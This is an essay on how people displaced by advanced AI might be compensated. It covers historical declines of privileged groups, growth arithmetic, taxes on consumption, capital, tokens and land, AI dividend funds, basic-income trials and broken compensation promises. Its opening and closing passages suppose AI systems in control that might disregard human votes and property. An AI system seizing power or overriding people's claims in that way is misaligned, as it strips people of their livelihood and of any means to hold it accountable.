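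If AI systems were in control, votes and organisations would count only as far as the systems chose to respect them, and no AI system would expect to become an old person. People would depend on their property, and on the two reasons for respecting it that Hanson and Salib and Goldstein suggest. Even AI systems that never broke a property law could raise taxes until owners had to sell. Suppose a family with an income of $20,000 owned land that a data centre would rent for $50,000 a year, and the government taxed land at half its rental value. The family could not pay the $25,000 tax and would have to sell. Lloyd George's land taxes failed partly because landowners still had friends in Parliament, and people might have no such friends in a government run by AI systems.

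### Slow declines and missing heirs

A group that declines slowly can still come to harm. The British peers lost their power over more than a century, and most of them lived comfortably throughout. The Manchu bannermen, hereditary soldiers of China's Qing dynasty, also declined slowly. They lived on state stipends from the seventeenth century, and the law kept most of them out of other work. By the mid-nineteenth century they were of little military use. The government kept paying them, but the stipends bought less and less. In October 1911 revolutionaries killed thousands of Manchus in the city of Xi'an, perhaps as many as 20,000. The new republic promised to continue the stipends, but paid them irregularly and stopped in the 1920s.

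Duvenaud expects something similar with AI. He thinks people might live in luxury for a long time while the AI economy grows, and come under pressure only when land or energy runs short. Others in that economy might then see a family's acre of land as a selfish waste, because the same resources could support a huge number of artificial minds.

Suppose a family's income starts at $50,000 a year and doubles every ten years, while its land rent starts at $1,000 a year and doubles every five. After 20 years the family earns $200,000 and pays $16,000, so it is far richer and would not have felt any decline. After 50 years it earns $1.6 million and pays about $1 million, and after 60 years the rent exceeds its income.

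Counting only the groups whose heirs are still around is also a mistake. The claim that the descendants of Europe's nobles are still rich is usually based on Britain, and on families that still have their titles. In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land without compensation in November 1917. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany confiscated every estate larger than 100 hectares. If 90 out of 100 noble families lose everything and the other ten are worth £50 million each, the average fortune is £50 million among families that still have estates, but £5 million among all 100. The 4,200 landowners in the Victorian survey are a better sample than today's dukes, because they include the families who later sold everything.

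## How advanced AI could make losses easier to compensate

Compensating the handloom weavers would have been expensive. If Bolton's wages were typical, restoring 240,000 weavers in 1830 to their 1815 earnings would have cost about £5 million a year, when all poor relief in England and Wales cost only about £7 million. The £5 million is probably too high, because many weavers worked part-time. Compensating people who lose their work to advanced AI might take a much smaller share of a much larger economy. They also have advantages the weavers lacked, including a welfare state, the vote, some warning, and AI as an adviser, though each helps only under certain conditions.

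### Growth and the cost of replacing wages

Suppose a country's total income is 100 and wages make up 60 of it. AI then takes over all paid work, and the government pays people what they used to earn. The payments take 30% of total income if the economy has doubled, and 6% if it has grown tenfold.

Growth makes absolute losses cheap to compensate, but not relative ones, because keeping people's old share of income would take 60% of all income however large the economy became.

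Output also has to grow soon enough to fund the compensation. If AI replaced half of all wages while output rose by only a tenth, compensation would take 27% of income, over four times the share needed to replace every wage if output had grown tenfold. This could happen if the machines were only slightly cheaper than the workers they replaced. An economy growing at 2.5% a year takes 28 years to double and 93 years to grow tenfold. At 25% a year, doubling would take about three years and growing tenfold about ten. Governments in rich countries already collect about a third of national income, much of it from wages, and they would also have to replace the revenue lost when wages disappeared.

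Prices may not fall evenly. Suppose 20 of the 60 was spent on things that depend on land and energy, such as housing and food, and 40 on things machines can make. In the tenfold economy, machine-made things cost half as much, but things that depend on land and energy cost ten times as much because the supply of land and energy has barely grown. The same purchases then cost 220, or 22% of total income.

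Trammell and Patel estimate in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. They also point out that most of the price of an ordinary house comes from the building and from being near other people. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation, which would help tenants but hurt families whose home is their only large asset.

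### From poor relief to the welfare state

In the early nineteenth century, English parishes supported the poor out of a local property tax. Spending peaked at about 2% of national income around 1820. The people who paid the tax ran the system, and many of them resented the cost. In 1834 Parliament passed a law intended to limit help for able-bodied people to those who entered a workhouse, and spending fell from £6.3 million that year to £4.0 million in 1837. Few of the poor could vote, and until 1918 a man who accepted relief generally lost any vote he had.

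Rich countries now spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other benefits, and the recipients can vote. Governments can also pay people quickly. In 2020, the first American pandemic payments began to reach bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed.

But welfare states mostly support people who are old, ill or briefly out of work. In most American states, unemployment benefits normally stop after 26 weeks. The money also comes largely from taxes on wages, so mass displacement would cut the government's income just as more people needed help, and the government could compensate them only if it found something else to tax.

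### Public warning

People are arguing about displacement by AI before most of it has happened, while workers can still strike and vote. Legislators already have many proposals to consider. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to a tax on windfall profits. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment.

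Governments can fail to act even on a precise warning. The trustees of Social Security have forecast for more than thirty years that its reserves would run out. The old-age fund is now expected to run out in 2032, and Hill and Menke say in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that pensioners would then face a 22% cut. In 1983, Congress agreed on a rescue only months before the money was due to run out. Displacement by AI has no such deadline, and if a government waits for mass unemployment, the unemployed may by then have lost most of their leverage.

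### AI as adviser and representative

People who lose their jobs often deal with landlords, employers and benefit offices without expert help. In American eviction cases, roughly 4% of tenants have a lawyer, compared with over 80% of landlords. About a fifth of the people entitled to the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, do not claim it. An AI adviser that cost a few dollars a month could read a tenant's lease or fill in a worker's claim. It could also help people act together, for example by summarising what thousands of union members want or finding the clause in a bill that would hurt them.

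An AI adviser is useful only if it is loyal to the person it advises. A lawyer who secretly worked for both sides could lose her licence, but few laws impose a similar duty of loyalty on chatbots, and the same company might supply them to both a tenant and the landlord. Models can also misjudge what someone wants. Ford and colleagues found that models' estimates of other people's preferences contradict one another. The other side will have advisers too, perhaps better ones. People who have no help now are likely to gain the most.

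Advice also cannot give workers bargaining power they don't have. Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth $30 an hour to her employer and her best other offer is $18. They could settle anywhere in between, and a good adviser might get her $27 when she would otherwise have accepted $20. If an AI system could do her work for $2 an hour, no negotiator could get her much more than $2 from her employer.

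### Taxing consumption, capital and compute

If wages shrink, governments have to tax something else. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. The government would pay the proceeds out equally, so people who spend little would get back more than they paid in tax.

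A 25% tax on purchases takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages, profits or old savings. The share is the same whether they spend now or in thirty years, so the tax does not discourage saving. By contrast, a tax on investment income penalizes people who wait to spend. If someone saves $100 at 5% a year for thirty years, she has $432 to spend. If the government takes 40% of the return each year, she has $243, which is 44% less. She would have paid none of this tax if she had spent the $100 at once. People then save less, firms build fewer machines and there is less income to share.

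Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for rents, meaning income above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile. A government can tax monopoly profits or the rent on bare land heavily without discouraging production. But it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

For the same reason, they would not yet tax the computing hardware or robots that firms use in production, but they would tax AI services that households buy. One version is a token tax, which is charged on the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that a token tax would work only for a while. As AI software becomes abundant, income would move to the owners of the hardware it runs on, and companies could also avoid some of the tax by underpricing the software. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*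 (2026) reports that some scholars think robot taxes are hard to define, administer and justify.

Consumption taxes would raise much less if AI systems, or a few owners who already had everything they wanted, reinvested nearly all the income. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Suppose the capital is 1,000 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax raises 48 in the first year, and revenue then grows by 15% a year. If people are less willing to wait, the best rate in one of their examples is about 11%. That raises 132 in the first year, but revenue then grows by only 7% a year.

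The model assumes that AI systems that own all the capital still pay taxes to a human government. Collecting the tax would probably be much harder than choosing the rate.

Trammell and Patel favor a progressive worldwide tax on capital. In the past, adding machines made workers relatively scarce and raised wages, which limited the gap between workers and the owners of capital. Full automation would remove that limit, and rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, although it would slow growth.

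They later added that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would not slow growth, but that ownership would still become ever more concentrated. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is partly about whether concentrated ownership matters when everyone has enough to spend. A consumption tax looks better to people who worry only about absolute losses than to people who think that a few people who owned everything would also make the decisions.

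Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is then the main remedy. He says the debate conflates separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a given tax. Another reply, *dos capital*, objects that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. The assumption about labour's share is open to dispute, because if people kept spending a tenth of their income on human company and performance, wages would remain and could be taxed.

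### Dividend funds and early shares

Governments can also own part of the AI economy and pay people from the returns. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built with oil revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes doing the same with AI by having the largest AI companies give the American government 5% of their shares, which Hill and Menke value at about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%, which he would collect through a tax payable in shares on companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue (Infostart, *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak*, 2026). Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the resulting government holding at $7 trillion.

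The table compares these with Norway's fund, which Hill and Menke value at $2.2 trillion, and assumes that each fund pays out 4% a year.

| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal | $2,300 | $90 |
| Sanders's proposal | $20,500 | $820 |
| Norway's existing fund | $390,000 | $16,000 |

Neither American fund would come close to replacing a wage today, but either could work as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the returns would be modest if AI stalled and would rise if AI transformed the economy, which is when people would need them. If AI shares became twenty times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay about $16,000 a year and Altman's less than $2,000. Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would eventually spend all its capital, and they want a permanent fund like Norway's.

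Cameron thinks AI companies are a poor basis for a wealth fund because they are so unlike the oil industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. Oil states also found that governments come to depend on the industry that pays them. A government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever it restricted them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. Still, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock.

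Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" and that Elon Musk says he intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says that Anthropic would add 2% each time the company grew by 50% above a baseline, and that the terms may change. It quotes Anthropic as considering payments to nonprofits or "specific populations", so the fund need not pay everyone.

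Instead of running a fund, a government could give each person shares directly, an idea called universal basic capital. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave about 148 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for a few dollars, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* concludes that people should not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings. But then a family in an emergency could not raise money from its only large asset.

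### What cash-transfer trials measured

Researchers have tested regular, unconditional payments in several countries. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest American trials. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. People who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less on average. They reported less stress at first, but that benefit had mostly disappeared by the second year.

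In a German trial, just over 100 single people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as many hours as the comparison group. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. Recipients were slightly more likely to find work than other unemployed people, though a change in benefit rules in the second year makes that result hard to interpret. They also reported being more satisfied with their lives. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes similar results in the wider evidence, with small effects on work and gains in well-being, and notes that no country has made a basic income permanent.

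The American, German and Finnish trials are good evidence that people would not stop working if they received a modest payment, which matters while AI automates only some jobs. They are much weaker evidence about full automation. The German recipients could keep working because they had jobs, and everyone in the trials lived among people who still worked and paid taxes. The trials also ended on a known date, so nobody had to rely on the money for life. None of them tested whether the people who gained from automation would keep paying, because donors funded the American and German trials and the Finnish government funded its own.

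### Can owners move their capital away?

Factories and data centres stay where they are built, but owners can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country has twice as much capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. Under full automation, owners would not need a trained workforce, so they could build almost anywhere with power.

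Consumption taxes are harder to escape because people care more about where they live than about where their machines are. A fund could also charge companies according to how much they sell in a country, so they could not avoid the charge by moving their data centres. Land cannot move, and a land tax could raise a lot if the economy grew enough. If total income grew from 100 to 1,000 and natural resources still received 5% of it, a tax that took all of that 5% would raise 50, close to the 60 that people once earned in wages. If income only doubled, the tax would raise 10. Trammell and Patel are right that a land tax could not stop extreme inequality, but it might pay for a decent minimum. The tax would need to separate the value of land from the value of what people had built on it, and homeowners would oppose it.

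American politicians are more likely to start with data centres. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a federal tax on their receipts, and voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local measures, according to *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) by the law firm Akin. The firm thinks parts of the draft may pass even if the whole does not. A narrower proposal, to end a tax break for AI data centres, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $9 per American per year.

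### Gains in a few countries

The growth arithmetic assumes that people who lose wages live under the same government as the people who gain. Call centres and similar firms employ nearly two million people in the Philippines, mostly to serve foreign clients. If an American company replaced some of these workers with an AI system, its profits would be in the United States, under a different government from the people who lost their jobs.

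Poor countries have usually grown by bringing in foreign equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working when machines no longer need workers. A government could still tax its own citizens' spending, but those citizens would have less to spend.

Suppose world income is 100, and the United States and China together receive 43 of it. World income then grows tenfold, all of the growth goes to those two countries, and wages disappear everywhere else. Replacing the lost wages, about 34, would cost the United States and China 3.6% of their income. That is small compared with their gains, but it is more than ten times the share of national income that rich donor countries gave in aid in 2024 (about 0.33%), and no treaty would oblige the United States and China to pay it.

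Some governments are trying to bargain with resources AI companies still need, such as Malaysia's water, power and land for data centres. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that Google agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply, about 1% of a $15 billion investment. The prime minister has also asked two ministries to study a fund that would pay Malaysians dividends from AI, but the government has not said where the money would come from. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a national AI dividend fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026), which would also be hard to finance if most AI profits go to foreign companies.

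### When promises bind

The people who gain from a change often promise to compensate those who lose, but have little reason to pay once the change has happened. When President Kennedy asked Congress in 1962 to let him cut tariffs, American unions supported him, partly because the law promised help to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The unions had little leverage after the tariffs had fallen. No group of workers received the promised help until 1969. Congress later made it easier to get, but by the time Chinese imports arrived, the programme replaced hardly any of the lost earnings, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

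Powerful people have been compensated more reliably for their losses. When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay until 1838. In January 1865, during the American Civil War, General Sherman set aside coastal land for freed families in plots of up to 40 acres, and about 40,000 people settled there. By the end of that year, President Johnson had ordered most of the land returned to its former owners.

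Being able to vote helps people secure compensation but does not guarantee it. In 2021 Congress temporarily raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 per child and paid half of it monthly. The child poverty rate, by the government measure that counts such benefits, fell to 5.2% that year. Congress let the increase expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

Alaska protected its fund better than its dividend. The state constitution forbids the legislature to spend the fund's principal, but in 2016 the governor halved the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Voters cared enough to elect a governor in 2018 who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula called for since then.

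A payment can also shrink as a share of national income even if it is made as promised. Suppose it starts at 30% of national income and rises by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After thirty years, recipients are 81% better off, but the payment has fallen to about 3% of national income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that owners of capital will lobby for payments to grow more slowly than the economy. Shares would avoid this decline because their value rises with the capital behind them.

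A promise of compensation is safer if people receive assets early, if the law ties payments to the size of the economy, and if breaking the promise would also hurt someone powerful. Under partial automation, displaced people could demand all three while their votes and remaining work still give them bargaining power. Under full automation with human owners, the people in charge could rewrite the law without losing much themselves, so whatever people had secured beforehand would matter most. If AI systems were in control, payments would depend on whether those systems accepted human claims, which would depend on the values developers had given them.

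Income also gives people limited influence. A government that supplied most people's income could stop paying those who protested. If people owned shares themselves, it would have to confiscate their property to cut off that income, which is more conspicuous. But owning shares does not always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares and controls about 60% of the votes, so a public fund could own half of such a company and still lose every vote. Any votes the fund did have would belong to the officials who ran it.

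Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about people's influence. They think redistribution becomes easier under full automation as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They also argue that people could have power because they can cause great damage, even if nobody needs their work. They suggest that societies could maintain this power deliberately, as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit. Relying on this power for income would be risky, because a ruler who feared what citizens could do might pay them, but might also find it cheaper to watch and disarm them.
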